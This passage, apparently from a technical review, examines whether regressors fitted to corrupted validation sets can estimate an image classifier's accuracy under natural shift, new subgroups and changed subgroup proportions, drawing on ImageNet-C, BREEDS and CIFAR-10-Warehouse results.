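Here k is the number of types, m is the number of strengths per type, and ρ is the correlation between the deviations from the line at two strengths of the same type. If ρ were 0.9, the 95 sets would carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. The true value of ρ depends on the classifier and the summary.

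The types also overlap. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) measured how much by training networks on images with one corruption and testing them on images with another. A pair of corruptions scores 1 if training on either one protects a network against the other as well as training on the other directly would, and 0 if it gives no protection. Among the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions, the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped substantially, and results were very similar for two different network designs.

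Laugros and colleagues also found that two simple corruptions, painting over the edges of an image and covering a random square within it, didn't overlap with any of the 15. Three of four networks built to be more robust did worse than an ordinary network on both. This is indirect evidence about regressors, because corruptions can overlap in robustness without having the same relation between DoC and accuracy. But it does suggest that the corrupted sets contain many near repeats and leave out some ordinary kinds of damage. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) supports this. Its selected groups of corruptions tracked networks' robustness to natural shifts better on average than ImageNet-C did, and the group it offers as an example is the one with the least overlap.

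Even when the corruptions don't overlap, all 95 copies of the validation set show the same objects in the same proportions. Every copy therefore has the same mix of labels, so the data used to fit the regressor contains no examples of label shift.

Near repeats also distort tests of a regressor. If a researcher splits the 95 sets at random, the regressor may be fitted to light and heavy fog and then tested on medium fog, which will make its error look too small. Guillory and colleagues avoided this by putting all shifts known to be similar into the same group, then fitting on one group and testing on another.

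### Are real shifts restricted enough?

Garg and colleagues' proposition allows shifts that never happen, such as a hospital where every clear X-ray means pneumonia. If real shifts form a small and regular family, a summary could determine accuracy well enough within it. This is compatible with the proposition, which rules out estimation only when nothing restricts the shift. Han and colleagues say the same of their own result.

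Garg and colleagues describe one such family in a simple model with two features. The first feature always separates the classes, and the second is a spurious cue that matches the class more often in some datasets than in others. If only the cue's reliability changes, their estimator, ATC, recovers the target accuracy exactly, given enough data. But if the range of the first feature also narrows, ATC overestimates the accuracy. The restriction on the shift therefore has to suit the estimator.

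Whether real shifts are restricted is an empirical question. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) offers some encouraging evidence from replication studies in which many sites ran the same experiment. Both the participants and the relation between their characteristics and the outcomes differed across sites. With the two kinds of change on a common scale, the researchers could use the visible change in participants to put a useful limit on the hidden change in that relation. Methods that ignored the differences between sites gave ranges that missed the true result too often, while methods based on the worst case gave ranges too wide to be useful.

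That evidence concerns the effects measured in experiments, and it may not carry over to a classifier's accuracy. The researchers also needed outcomes from many sites to discover the pattern. Someone who claims that hospital shifts are restricted would likewise need labelled X-rays from many hospitals, chosen in much the same way as future customers will be, with the error reported for each hospital. An average could hide the failures that matter. Dwork and colleagues note that an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of the domains and nothing but errors in the rest.

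The support for such a claim depends on the number of hospitals tested. Suppose a vendor fits a regressor, then tests it at n further hospitals, and the next customer is effectively another random draw from the same group. Each of the n + 1 hospitals is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance that the new one has a larger error than all the test hospitals is 1/(n + 1). With five test hospitals, that is about 17%. Getting it down to 5% takes 19, however many X-rays each has labelled. Testing on the 19 types of corruption in ImageNet-C would not justify the same 5% figure for a new hospital, because a hospital isn't a random draw from a list of blurs and noises.

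## Do corrupted validation sets predict accuracy under natural shift?

A regressor fitted to corrupted validation sets could still work at a new hospital, which isn't a random draw from those corruptions, if its summary had the same relation to accuracy under natural shift. Guillory and colleagues checked this for seven summaries. Only the two that use class probabilities gave better estimates on natural shifts than average confidence (AC), which needs no fitting.

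### From corrupted images to natural ones

The researchers divided their datasets into three groups of similar shifts. The first group has 11 types of corruption: three noises, four weather effects and four digital effects. The second has eight, which are four blurs and the four extra types in ImageNet-C, including a fifth blur. The third has the six natural datasets, from ImageNet-V2 to sketches. For each summary and each of 12 classifiers, the researchers fitted a straight line to the first group and used it to estimate accuracy on the other two. These are the MAEs in percentage points, averaged over the classifiers:

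| Estimator | Eight unseen corruptions | Six natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, unchanged | 32.8 | 23.4 |
| AC | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| DoC used directly | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| DoC with a fitted line | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Difference of average entropy (DoE) | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Rotation prediction | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| AUC of a domain classifier | 4.2 | 20.7 |
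| Proxy A-distance | 5.2 | 33.5 |

AC's error on natural shifts is 9.2 points in the paper's text but 8.7 in its full results table, so fitted DoC cut it by either 46% or 43%. Fitted DoC also gave better estimates for a single ResNet-101 than average confidence did for an ensemble of five ResNets, although earlier research had found the confidence of such ensembles to be the most reliable under shift.

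A regressor's success on unseen corruptions is poor evidence that it will work on natural shifts. On unseen corruptions, six of the seven fitted summaries beat AC, and their errors lay within 1.4 points of one another. The Fréchet distance had the lowest error there, but its error was three times as large on natural shifts, while DoC's rose by only about a point. The proxy A-distance, which measures how easily a second classifier can tell source from target, did worse on natural shifts than assuming that accuracy hadn't changed.

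The test on unseen corruptions was also easier than the grouping suggests. Speckle noise, in the second group, resembles the noises in the first. Pixelation and JPEG compression, in the first group, also have much in common with the blurs in the second, according to overlap measurements by Laugros and colleagues.

### A strong correlation with the wrong line

The domain classifiers' distances failed to predict accuracy on natural shifts, even though they were strongly correlated with the loss of accuracy there. Across all the classifiers and natural datasets, only the confidence and entropy measures had a stronger correlation. Guillory and colleagues explain that a correlation describes the best line through the natural datasets, which can only be found by knowing the accuracy on each one. The regressors were trained only on corruptions and had overfitted to them.

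Suppose, for example, that accuracy falls by 20 points per unit of distance under corruption but by 8 points per unit under natural shift. Distance is then perfectly correlated with accuracy within each kind of shift. But for a natural dataset at a distance of 2, a line fitted to the corruptions predicts a drop of 40 points when the true drop is 16.

The problem also occurs with tabular data, where shift-detection measures transfer poorly. *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* attributes this to the measures not being expressive enough. A domain classifier is also a shift detector, because it learns to recognise whether data have changed, not whether the change affects the performance of the classifier under evaluation.

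### How much the fitted line is worth

Fitting a line to the first group of corruptions reduced the error on natural shifts by 2.2 points compared with direct DoC. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the line to the second group instead, the error fell by only 0.6 points, to 6.6.

The choice of corruptions mattered more for some other summaries. Switching from the first group to the second raised the error of rotation prediction from 11.5 to 18.9 points but lowered the error of the domain classifier's AUC from 20.7 to 13.3. DoE's error rose to 9.6 points, so it lost its advantage over AC. Without labels from the target, a hospital would have no direct way to tell which group was the better choice.

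The averages also combine easy and hard targets. AC was accurate to within 5 points on the video frames and on one version of ImageNet-V2, but its errors were much larger on sketches and renditions. Fitted DoC roughly halved the error on each kind of natural shift, but its error on sketches and renditions was still larger than AC's error on the other datasets. Half of the six targets are versions of ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, so the 5.0-point average probably understates the error under a larger shift.

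### Classifiers trained on altered images

The fitted line helped least with classifiers trained to resist corruption, and it did worse than AC for the one trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, a similar method. The average drops in accuracy that Guillory and colleagues report help to explain why:

| Classifier | Drop under corruption (points) | Drop under natural shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
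| ResNet-50 | 37 | 25 |
| AugMix | 29 | 23 |
| DeepAugment | 26 | 22 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 20 | 20 |
| Average of all 12 classifiers | 33 | 23 |

The classifier trained with both methods lost 17 fewer points of accuracy than the ResNet-50 under corruption, but only 5 fewer under natural shift, which was tested with new photographs and sketches. This difference probably made accuracy on corrupted images a worse predictor of accuracy under natural shift. Guillory and colleagues suggest another cause. They compared each corrupted set with clean source images, although the AugMix classifiers had trained on altered ones, and this may have distorted the measured differences.

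The evidence for the exception is weak, because only three of the 12 classifiers had this kind of training, and fitted DoC still helped with the one that used DeepAugment alone.

### ImageNet-A and natural fitting sets

ImageNet-A is the hardest target that Guillory and colleagues tried. Its creators downloaded labelled photographs from Flickr and other sites, then kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*). The photographs are unaltered, but they were chosen to be hard for classifiers of that type.

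Guillory and colleagues used this dataset to compare the 11 corruptions with the six natural datasets as fitting sets. They also tried the natural fitting sets on corrupted targets. The table gives the MAEs in points:

| Summary | ImageNet-A, fitted on corruptions | ImageNet-A, fitted on natural shifts | Eight corruptions, fitted on other corruptions | Eight corruptions, fitted on natural shifts |
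|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoC | 38.8 | 29.2 | 3.9 | 9.6 |
| DoE | 52.4 | 37.1 | 4.5 | 18.6 |
| Fréchet distance | 71.3 | 69.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| MMD | 73.8 | 72.4 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Proxy A-distance | 110.9 | 73.4 | 5.2 | 13.4 |

AC had an error of 47.6 points on ImageNet-A. When the regressors were fitted on corruptions alone, only DoC had a lower error. The proxy A-distance's error of 110.9 points is possible because a straight line can predict accuracies below 0% or above 100%.

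Every method's error on ImageNet-A, not only DoC's, fell when natural datasets replaced the corruptions as training data. This is direct evidence that labelled natural data can give a regressor information that corrupted copies of the source data cannot. Only six natural datasets, three of them nearly alike, did better than 11 types of corruption at five strengths each.

Natural fitting sets weren't better for every target, however. On the eight corruptions, DoC's error rose to 9.6 points when it was fitted to natural shifts, worse than both AC (7.5) and DoC without any fitting (4.3). A likely reason is that the natural datasets need a steeper line. Lines fitted to corruptions tended to overestimate accuracy on natural shifts, so accuracy there must fall further for each point of lost confidence. A steeper line helps on ImageNet-A, where classifiers are often confidently wrong, but it would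 overestimate the accuracy lost to blur. The Fréchet distance transferred fairly well from natural shifts to corruptions, although it had transferred badly in the other direction.

The researchers tested the regressors fitted to natural shifts on only one natural target, ImageNet-A. They did not, for example, fit a regressor to video frames and sketches and test it on renditions, so we can't tell from this experiment how much natural fitting sets would reduce the 5.0-point error on more ordinary natural shifts.

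ImageNet-A's difficulty also depends strongly on the classifier. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better on ImageNet-A than random guessing, which would give 0.5%. For models above the ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The 29-point error is for the classifiers that Guillory and colleagues tested, and it could be very different for more accurate ones. A single straight line fitted across models would also fit poorly, because the slope changes so sharply.

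### Robustness is a different question from accuracy

Researchers often use corrupted images to compare how robust classifiers are, but images that rank classifiers correctly can still give bad estimates of each one's accuracy on a new dataset. Suppose three classifiers score 70%, 60% and 50% on corrupted images and 50%, 45% and 40% on naturally shifted ones. The order is the same, but the scores on corrupted images overestimate accuracy under natural shift by 20, 15 and 10 points.

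Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to corruption goes with robustness to natural shift, using 204 ImageNet models. More accurate models usually do better on every test set, which could make the two kinds of robustness look related when they aren't. The researchers therefore measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's target accuracy exceeds the accuracy expected from its source accuracy:

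effective robustness = target accuracy − β(source accuracy)

Here β is the trend fitted to models that were not trained specifically for robustness. If models with 80% source accuracy usually reach 70% on the target, one that reaches 75% has an effective robustness of 5 points.

Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as Gaussian blur and changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions. But models trained on blur or brightness changes did not gain much robustness to newly collected datasets, so the correlation doesn't seem to be causal.

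The low correlation on ImageNet-V2 may partly reflect small differences in robustness between models, since even the best models trained on far more data exceeded their expected accuracy there by only a point or two. But on artistic renditions, combining DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy 11.2 points above the trend. Whether robustness to corruption carries over to a natural shift therefore depends on the shift as well as the corruption.

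These results don't contradict the 5.0-point error of fitted DoC. Taori and colleagues used corrupted images to compare classifiers, without using the classifiers' confidence on the natural target. DoC uses that confidence and needs the corrupted images only to estimate how much accuracy one classifier loses for a given drop in confidence. But because the correlation is low, a buyer who picks the classifier with the best score on corrupted images can't assume that it will also do best at the hospital.

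*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains* (2025) examines how to predict which American cities a language-model classifier will be least accurate in. Existing accuracy predictors often ranked datasets unstably, even when their estimates correlated well with accuracy. The rankings also changed with the model's architecture and the domain.

### Choosing better corruptions

Selecting corruptions carefully might help if some predict accuracy under natural shift better than others. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by how similarly training on each one affected a network's robustness to the others. Most categories correspond to an obvious type of visual change, such as blurs, changes of lighting or spatial transformations.

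The researchers then drew thousands of random selections of corruptions from these categories. For each selection, they measured how much accuracy 21 models lost under those corruptions, and correlated it with the accuracy the same models lost on five natural datasets. With six corruptions in each selection, the average correlation was 0.668 when they came from two categories, 0.694 from three and 0.716 from all six. Larger selections also correlated better, with 18 corruptions spread evenly over the six categories averaging 0.748. Selecting unevenly from the categories reduced the correlation. ImageNet-C and a related benchmark, ImageNet-P, both averaged 0.702 or less.

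However, both existing benchmarks did better than the new selections on ImageNet-V2, with correlations of 0.857 and 0.920 compared with 0.785. Laugros and colleagues don't know why. A selection that is better on average can therefore be worse for the target a buyer cares about.

These correlations look much stronger than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, but Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy, while Taori and colleagues subtracted the part that source accuracy already predicts. Laugros and colleagues state that their models had comparable source accuracies, which would make the raw losses fair to compare. But the 21 models range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large network pretrained on extra data, so some of the correlation may arise because better models do better everywhere.

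The practical advice for making fitting sets is to cover many categories of corruption evenly instead of adding more varieties of noise. This seems sensible, but a selection that ranks models well may not give a regressor the right slope. Guillory and colleagues' results are more direct evidence that the choice matters, because error with DoC was lower for their first group of corruptions than for their second. This fits the advice loosely, since the first group covers noise, weather and digital effects, while five of the eight types in the second are blurs. The first group also has more types, so its spread across categories may not be the only reason for its lower error.

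### Fitting on many natural datasets

Six natural datasets are very few for fitting a regression. In *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023) assembled 180 datasets that all contain the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They collected 143 from seven image-search and photo-sharing sites, using searches such as "a yellow dog" or "a cartoon deer", and removed unsuitable images by hand. They generated the other 37 from text prompts with Stable Diffusion.

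They fitted a straight line to 179 of the datasets, estimated accuracy on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. For comparison, they did the same with 188 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and two close imitations of it. The MAEs in points, averaged over 40 classifiers, were:

| Estimator | Corrupted sets | Warehouse sets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between classifiers, adapted for many datasets | 3.32 | 4.45 |
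| Nuclear norm | 3.58 | 5.48 |
| ATC | 3.74 | 6.64 |
| DoC | 3.81 | 6.75 |
| Fréchet distance | 6.04 | 7.35 |

The errors were larger on the Warehouse sets even though the regressors were trained on well over a hundred natural sets, so labelled natural data don't eliminate the problem. The errors also varied with the kind of image. For a ResNet-44, the average error over all the methods was 5.26 points on images from ordinary searches but 9.14 on cartoons, which look much less like the photographs in CIFAR-10.

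The Fréchet distance did almost as well as DoC on the Warehouse sets. But when Guillory and colleagues fitted both to corruptions, its error on natural shifts was more than twice DoC's. The two studies use different images and classifiers, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it supports the idea that much of the larger error came from the corrupted fitting sets and not from the distance itself.

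Sun and colleagues also found that evaluating on corruptions can favour the wrong estimator. For the ResNet-44, counting the images with a confidence above 0.9 worked best on corrupted sets. On the Warehouse sets, the agreement method was best for all three classifiers they report individually. Error also varied more between classifiers on the Warehouse sets, where the average over 13 methods ranged from about 2 to 12 points, compared with about 2 to 6 on corrupted sets.

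Leaving out one dataset at a time makes the test easy in both columns. A regressor tested on red objects from one search engine was trained on red objects from several others, and one tested on a corrupted copy of CIFAR-10 was probably trained on the same corruption applied to one of the imitations. Errors on images from an unfamiliar source could be larger than those in either column.

Dataset size may also explain some of the gap between the columns. The smallest Warehouse sets have only 300 images, so at a true accuracy of 80%, their measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.3 points. Most Warehouse sets have 1,000 to 6,000 images, which gives a standard error of 1.3 to 0.5 points. When Sun and colleagues reduced the number of test images, the estimates got worse on both collections, but more on the Warehouse sets.

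### Generated data

Generating images is a middle option between corrupting existing images and collecting new ones. A generative model can change more than an image's sharpness or colour, and its images come with labels because the user specifies what each should show. The Warehouse results suggest that generated images can be at least as challenging as natural ones. For the ResNet-44, the average error was 6.98 points on the Stable Diffusion sets, compared with 5.26 on ordinary image searches and 3.62 on corrupted sets.

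van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, use generated data in a different way, with no regressor. Their method, 3S, trains a generator on labelled source records. The user then supplies what is known about some features of the target population, such as its distribution of ages. The generator fills in the other features and the outcome, and the user scores the model directly on these artificial records.

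Van Breugel and colleagues trained models on American cancer patients and estimated their accuracy on British ones. Over several types of model, the average error was 2.3 points for 3S, 20.1 for DoC and 24.9 for ATC, although DoC and ATC received complete unlabelled British records and 3S received only some of the features. The seven errors listed for DoC average 17.5 points, not 20.1, and those for ATC average 22.7, not 24.9, but 3S has a much lower error either way. The researchers suggest that DoC and ATC did badly because both rely on a model's probabilities, which may be less suitable in the non-neural models common for tabular data.

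3S needs no labelled shifted data because it makes the strong assumption that, given the chosen features, everything else about a patient, including the outcome, follows the same distribution in both countries. The generator learned only from American records, so it can't reproduce a relation between features and outcomes that exists only in Britain. The small error shows that the assumption worked well for this pair of countries, but the researchers warn that users need to consider it carefully, especially for large shifts.

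MetaEvaluator, the 2026 regressor by Pham and colleagues, uses generated images as fitting sets. It also differs in design from Deng and Zheng's method, so we can't tell from its lower error how much of the improvement came from the generated images. A fair test would keep the regressor, the classifiers and the natural targets the same and change only the fitting sets.

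## Do corrupted validation sets work when the test data contain new subpopulations?

Corrupted validation sets help only partly when the target contains subgroups absent from training. A regressor fitted to blurred photographs of poodles and terriers has no example of how the classifier behaves on breeds missing from the classifier's training data. Garg and colleagues found that fitting a line to shifted images of familiar subgroups cut DoC's error on new subgroups by 39% to 61%, but the estimates were still off by 9 to 18 points on average.

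### How BREEDS creates new subgroups

To test an estimator on new subgroups, researchers have to know which subgroups the training data contained, and most datasets don't record this. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) avoids this problem by using ImageNet classes as subgroups of broader classes. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds of dog, so researchers can train a classifier to label poodles and terriers as "dog", then test whether it gives Dalmatians the same label.

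For the broad classes, the researchers started from WordNet, a database of word meanings that already includes ImageNet's classes. WordNet groups words by meaning rather than appearance, so umbrellas and roofs are both under "coverings". Its dog branch is also 25 times larger than its cat branch. They therefore edited the hierarchy by hand so that members of a group look alike and equally specific groups sit at the same level.

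The rest is automatic. A program takes all the broad classes at a chosen level, draws the same number of ImageNet classes for each, and splits these at random into a source set and a target set with no class in common. Santurkar and colleagues made four tasks this way:

| Task | Broad classes | Subgroups in each | Examples of broad classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | mammal, appliance |
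| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | ape, bear |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 4 | fence, ball |

In Living-17, for example, a classifier learns "bear" from two kinds of bear and then has to recognise two other kinds. All the photographs come from the same collection, so differences in cameras or collection procedure can't explain much of the result.

People can easily classify images from new subgroups. Santurkar and colleagues showed annotators source images from two unnamed classes and asked them to assign target images to one or the other. The annotators were only slightly less accurate on new subgroups than on familiar ones, while classifiers lost more than 30% of their accuracy in most cases. Training methods designed to make classifiers less sensitive to corruption helped only a little, which suggests that corruption and new subgroups are different problems.

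### A line fitted to familiar subgroups

Garg and colleagues trained classifiers on the source subgroups of each task, then tested them on 99 shifted datasets with the familiar subgroups and 99 with new ones. This matches the number of shifted versions of ImageNet they list (95 corrupted sets, three versions of ImageNet-V2 and one set of sketches). Both conditions therefore seem to contain the same kinds of alteration and to differ only in the subgroups. If so, the new subgroups always came with some other shift.

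The researchers used the familiar sets and their labels to fit a line for DoC, then used that line to estimate accuracy on the new sets. They chose a robust regression method, which limits the effect of a few unusual datasets. Since only four of the 99 fitting sets were natural, the line depended almost entirely on corrupted images.

For comparison, they used ATC, which needs only labelled source data to set its threshold. The MAEs on the new subgroups, in points, were:

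| Task | DoC used directly | DoC with a fitted line | Error removed by fitting | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 24.32 | 13.65 | 44% | 10.07 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.91 | 18.13 | 39% | 19.37 |
| Entity-13 | 22.18 | 8.63 | 61% | 8.01 |
| Entity-30 | 24.71 | 12.28 | 50% | 10.21 |

Using the labelled fitting sets reduced the error by more than 10 points on every task, compared with about 2 points in Guillory and colleagues' main test on natural shifts. But the remaining error averages 13 points, so a classifier estimated to be 80% accurate could easily be only 67% accurate. That error is too large for a hospital to rely on the estimate when deciding whether to buy a classifier.

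ATC did better than the fitted line on three of the four tasks without using any labelled shifted data, and Garg and colleagues count this against regressors. But the comparison is less secure than it looks, because ATC does worse than the fitted line on all four tasks in the paper's main results, which average four training runs of a DenseNet. There, the version of ATC that uses confidence, which is how the results above are labelled, has errors of 14.49, 20.12, 10.28 and 14.30 points, in the order of the table.

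A second version of ATC uses entropy, and its errors in the main results are 11.39, 18.26, 6.63 and 10.57. These are closer to the ATC column above, so the label may be a mistake. The entropy version beats the fitted line on three tasks and nearly matches it on Nonliving-26. Whether ATC or a fitted line is better therefore seems to depend on details such as the confidence score. Neither method is accurate enough on new subgroups.

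### Why more corruptions don't help

When Garg and colleagues plotted estimated against true accuracy, the new subgroups followed a different line from the familiar ones. They saw a similar gap for the other estimators they tried.

An invented example shows what this does to a regressor. Suppose a vendor's classifier is 80% accurate on source data, and that a line fitted to corrupted images of familiar subgroups gives

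drop in accuracy = 1 + 1.3 × DoC

Suppose also that the line for new subgroups has the same slope but an intercept 13 points higher:

drop in accuracy = 14 + 1.3 × DoC

The vendor knows only the first line, so its estimates for new subgroups are wrong by the same amount everywhere:

| DoC (points) | Estimate from the fitted line | True accuracy on new subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 53% |
| 20 | 53% | 40% |
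| 30 | 40% | 27% |

Adding fifty more types of corruption to the fitting sets would give the vendor more points near the first line and a more precise slope and intercept, but every estimate for new subgroups would still be 13 points too high. The vendor would get no warning from the quality of the fit or from the target's DoC, which can lie well within the range of the fitting sets.

In real data, the two lines are unlikely to be exactly parallel. Under very heavy noise, a classifier has to guess on every breed of dog, so the gap between familiar and new subgroups should shrink. But a 13-point gap is realistic. In the main DenseNet results, the error of DoC used directly was 10 to 16 points on familiar subgroups and 21 to 29 points on new ones, an average increase of 13 points. If nearly all of these estimates were too high, that increase is roughly the average gap between the lines.

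### New subgroups barely lower confidence

DoC can detect a loss of accuracy only if confidence falls too. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured the drop in confidence on unaltered photographs of new subgroups. On Living-17, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.2% on familiar subgroups to 56.8% on new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%.

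They then tested whether corruptions that lower accuracy as much as new subgroups do also lower confidence as much. They applied the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions, at all five strengths, to images of familiar subgroups. For each corruption type, they interpolated between strengths to find where accuracy fell as far as it did on the new subgroups. Averaged over four datasets, corruption at these matched strengths lowered confidence by 17.3 points, while new subgroups lowered it by 9.9.

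These measurements allow a rough calculation of how a regressor would do if it were fitted to corruptions and then applied to new subgroups. On Living-17, corruption lowered confidence by 19.0 points when accuracy fell by 32.4, which gives a slope of about 1.7. Confidence fell by only 8.9 points on the new subgroups, so a line with that slope predicts a drop in accuracy of 15.2 points, less than half the true one. The same calculation for all four datasets, in points, gives:

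| Dataset | True drop in accuracy | Drop in confidence under matched corruption | Drop in confidence on new subgroups | Predicted drop in accuracy | Estimate too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 30.3 | 18.6 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 12.7 |
| Living-17 | 32.4 | 19.0 | 8.9 | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| Nonliving-26 | 38.6 | 23.1 | 16.2 | 27.1 | 11.5 |
| iNaturalist | 12.6 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

The last two columns are approximate because they assume a straight line through zero. Their values are in the same range as the 9 to 18 points that remained after fitting in the experiment by Garg and colleagues. The two sets of figures don't match task by task, and shouldn't be expected to, because one set of targets contained unaltered photographs and the other contained corrupted ones.

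The gap probably exists because a blurred photograph looks damaged, while a photograph of an unfamiliar breed looks normal. The network's confidence falls much less on breeds missing from its training data than on poor-quality images.

Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the ImageNet and BREEDS datasets, the chance that a correct prediction had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell by 15 to 18 percentage points. Su and colleagues point out that rescaling confidence can't fix this, because it leaves the order of the predictions unchanged. Recalibrating the networks on familiar subgroups narrowed the calibration gap but didn't close it.

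Training on more subgroups may reduce the problem. The iNaturalist networks trained on 3,427 species and lost only 7 to 13 points of accuracy on new species. In the experiment with fitted DoC, the remaining error was smallest on Entity-13, with 20 subgroups per class, and largest on the two tasks with four. But the ImageNet-25 networks still lost around 30 points, even though their training data contained 383 subgroups, or about 15 per class on average.

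### How general is the result?

Garg and colleagues used only a straight-line regression on one summary, DoC. A regressor with more inputs, such as the average features or the spread of the predictions, might distinguish new subgroups from corrupted familiar ones, but they didn't test one. Such a regressor would need fitting sets that contain both to learn the distinction, and corrupted copies of the source data contain only familiar subgroups.

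The classifiers were convolutional networks trained from scratch. The researchers avoided pretraining because a network pretrained on ImageNet would already have learned from the withheld classes, so the subgroups wouldn't have been new to it. Most developers now start from a pretrained network, so the experiment doesn't represent usual practice. Su and colleagues provide some evidence that the problem isn't limited to older designs. On new subgroups, a vision transformer trained from scratch on Living-17 lost 37.2 points of accuracy but only 9.2 points of confidence. In a separate test, they found that pretraining reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

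The 99 target sets in each task also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all contain the same new subgroups and 95 of them are altered copies of the same photographs. For new subgroups, the experiment is therefore closer to four observations, one per task, than to 396. A different split of the same classes could give a larger or smaller error, and Santurkar and colleagues made some gentler and some harsher splits.

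### When only the proportions change

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) uses "subpopulation shift" to mean a milder change, in which the target contains the same subgroups as the source but in different proportions. Corrupted validation sets don't include this change either, but developers can handle it much more easily.

Suppose a dataset contains n inputs, and a share π_g of them belongs to subgroup g. If the classifier's accuracy on that subgroup is A_g, it gets n × π_g × A_g of the subgroup's inputs right. Adding up the subgroups and dividing by n gives

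accuracy = Σ_g π_g A_g

Overall accuracy is a weighted sum of the subgroup accuracies, so it can change even if the classifier's accuracy on every subgroup stays the same.

For an invented example, suppose an X-ray classifier is 95% accurate on patients who can stand and 60% accurate on patients who are X-rayed in bed. In the source data, 90% of patients can stand. At the new hospital, only 40% can:

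source accuracy = 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%

target accuracy = 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%

A hospital that knows how many of its patients are X-rayed in bed can do this calculation with the vendor's figures for each subgroup, without a regressor or any diagnoses of its own.

If the hospital doesn't know the proportions, confidence may reveal them, because average confidence is a weighted sum too. Suppose the classifier's average confidence is 96% on standing patients and 80% on those in bed. Average confidence is then 94.4% on the source and 86.4% on the target, so DoC is 8 points. With two subgroups, every possible mixture lies on a single line through zero, whose slope is

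(A₁ − A₂) / (C₁ − C₂) = (95 − 60) / (96 − 80) ≈ 2.2

where C₁ and C₂ are the two average confidences. With the unrounded slope, a DoC of 8 points gives the true drop of 17.5 points. The line that the vendor fitted to corrupted images would give 1 + 1.3 × 8 = 11.4 points, and its estimate of 80.1% would be 6 points too high.

The vendor can find the right line without labelling any new X-rays. It can leave some standing patients out of its labelled validation set to make sets in which 20%, 40% or 60% of the patients are in bed, then fit the line to those. The existing diagnoses still apply, as they do when a program blurs the images. The vendor needs a record of which subgroup each source patient belongs to. With three or more subgroups, a single line may not be enough, because two mixtures can have the same DoC but different accuracies.

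The method also assumes that accuracy and confidence within each subgroup stay the same. It can't handle a new subgroup, because the source data contain no examples of it and nobody has measured the model's accuracy on it. If 20% of the hospital's patients belonged to such a subgroup, the overall accuracy could be anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide, even if the hospital knew the exact accuracy on the other 80%.

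Garg and colleagues tested estimators on two collections that involve changes in proportions, although they didn't fit a regressor on either. For the satellite images of FMoW, they trained on pictures from 2002 to 2012 and treated five world regions as subpopulations. They made 12 target sets from two later periods, with the regions taken separately and together. For CivilComments, a language model had to decide whether online comments were toxic, and the target sets depended on which groups of people a comment mentioned, such as women, Muslims or Black people. After temperature scaling, the MAEs were:

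| Estimator | FMoW | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.84 | 11.03 |
| DoC used directly | 4.45 | 10.99 |
| ATC (confidence version) | 2.70 | 7.14 |

DoC's errors on both are much smaller than its errors of 21 to 29 points on the new subgroups of BREEDS. This fits the idea that familiar subgroups in new proportions are easier to handle, but other differences could also contribute to the gap. The satellite images also changed over time, and most of the BREEDS targets were corrupted.

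### Rare subgroups and misleading cues

A change in proportions can still defeat an estimator if the classifier relies on a misleading cue. The benchmark by Yu and colleagues includes three targets that consist entirely of the subgroup on which classifiers usually do worst. These are waterbirds photographed on land, blond men, and chest X-rays of ill women. For each target, the researchers ranked 30 models by their estimated accuracy and compared this with the true ranking:

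| Target | Rank correlation for DoC | Average over ten estimators |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 0.825 | 0.059 |
| Blond men | 0.369 | 0.042 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.752 | −0.248 |

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average was 0.746. The negative result for chest X-rays means the models with the best DoC scores tended to be the least accurate.

Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. Most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, so a classifier may learn to use sex as a cue for hair colour. It then labels a blond man "not blond" with high confidence. Corrupted copies of the training photographs would help little in fitting a regressor for this case, because sex still predicts hair colour in them.

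The researchers also ran five of the estimators on each category of PACS separately, where no such cue is tied to the subgroup. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so restricting the target to one subgroup isn't enough to cause the failure. These results concern the ranking of models, not the size of the error. The set of blond men also has only 180 photographs.

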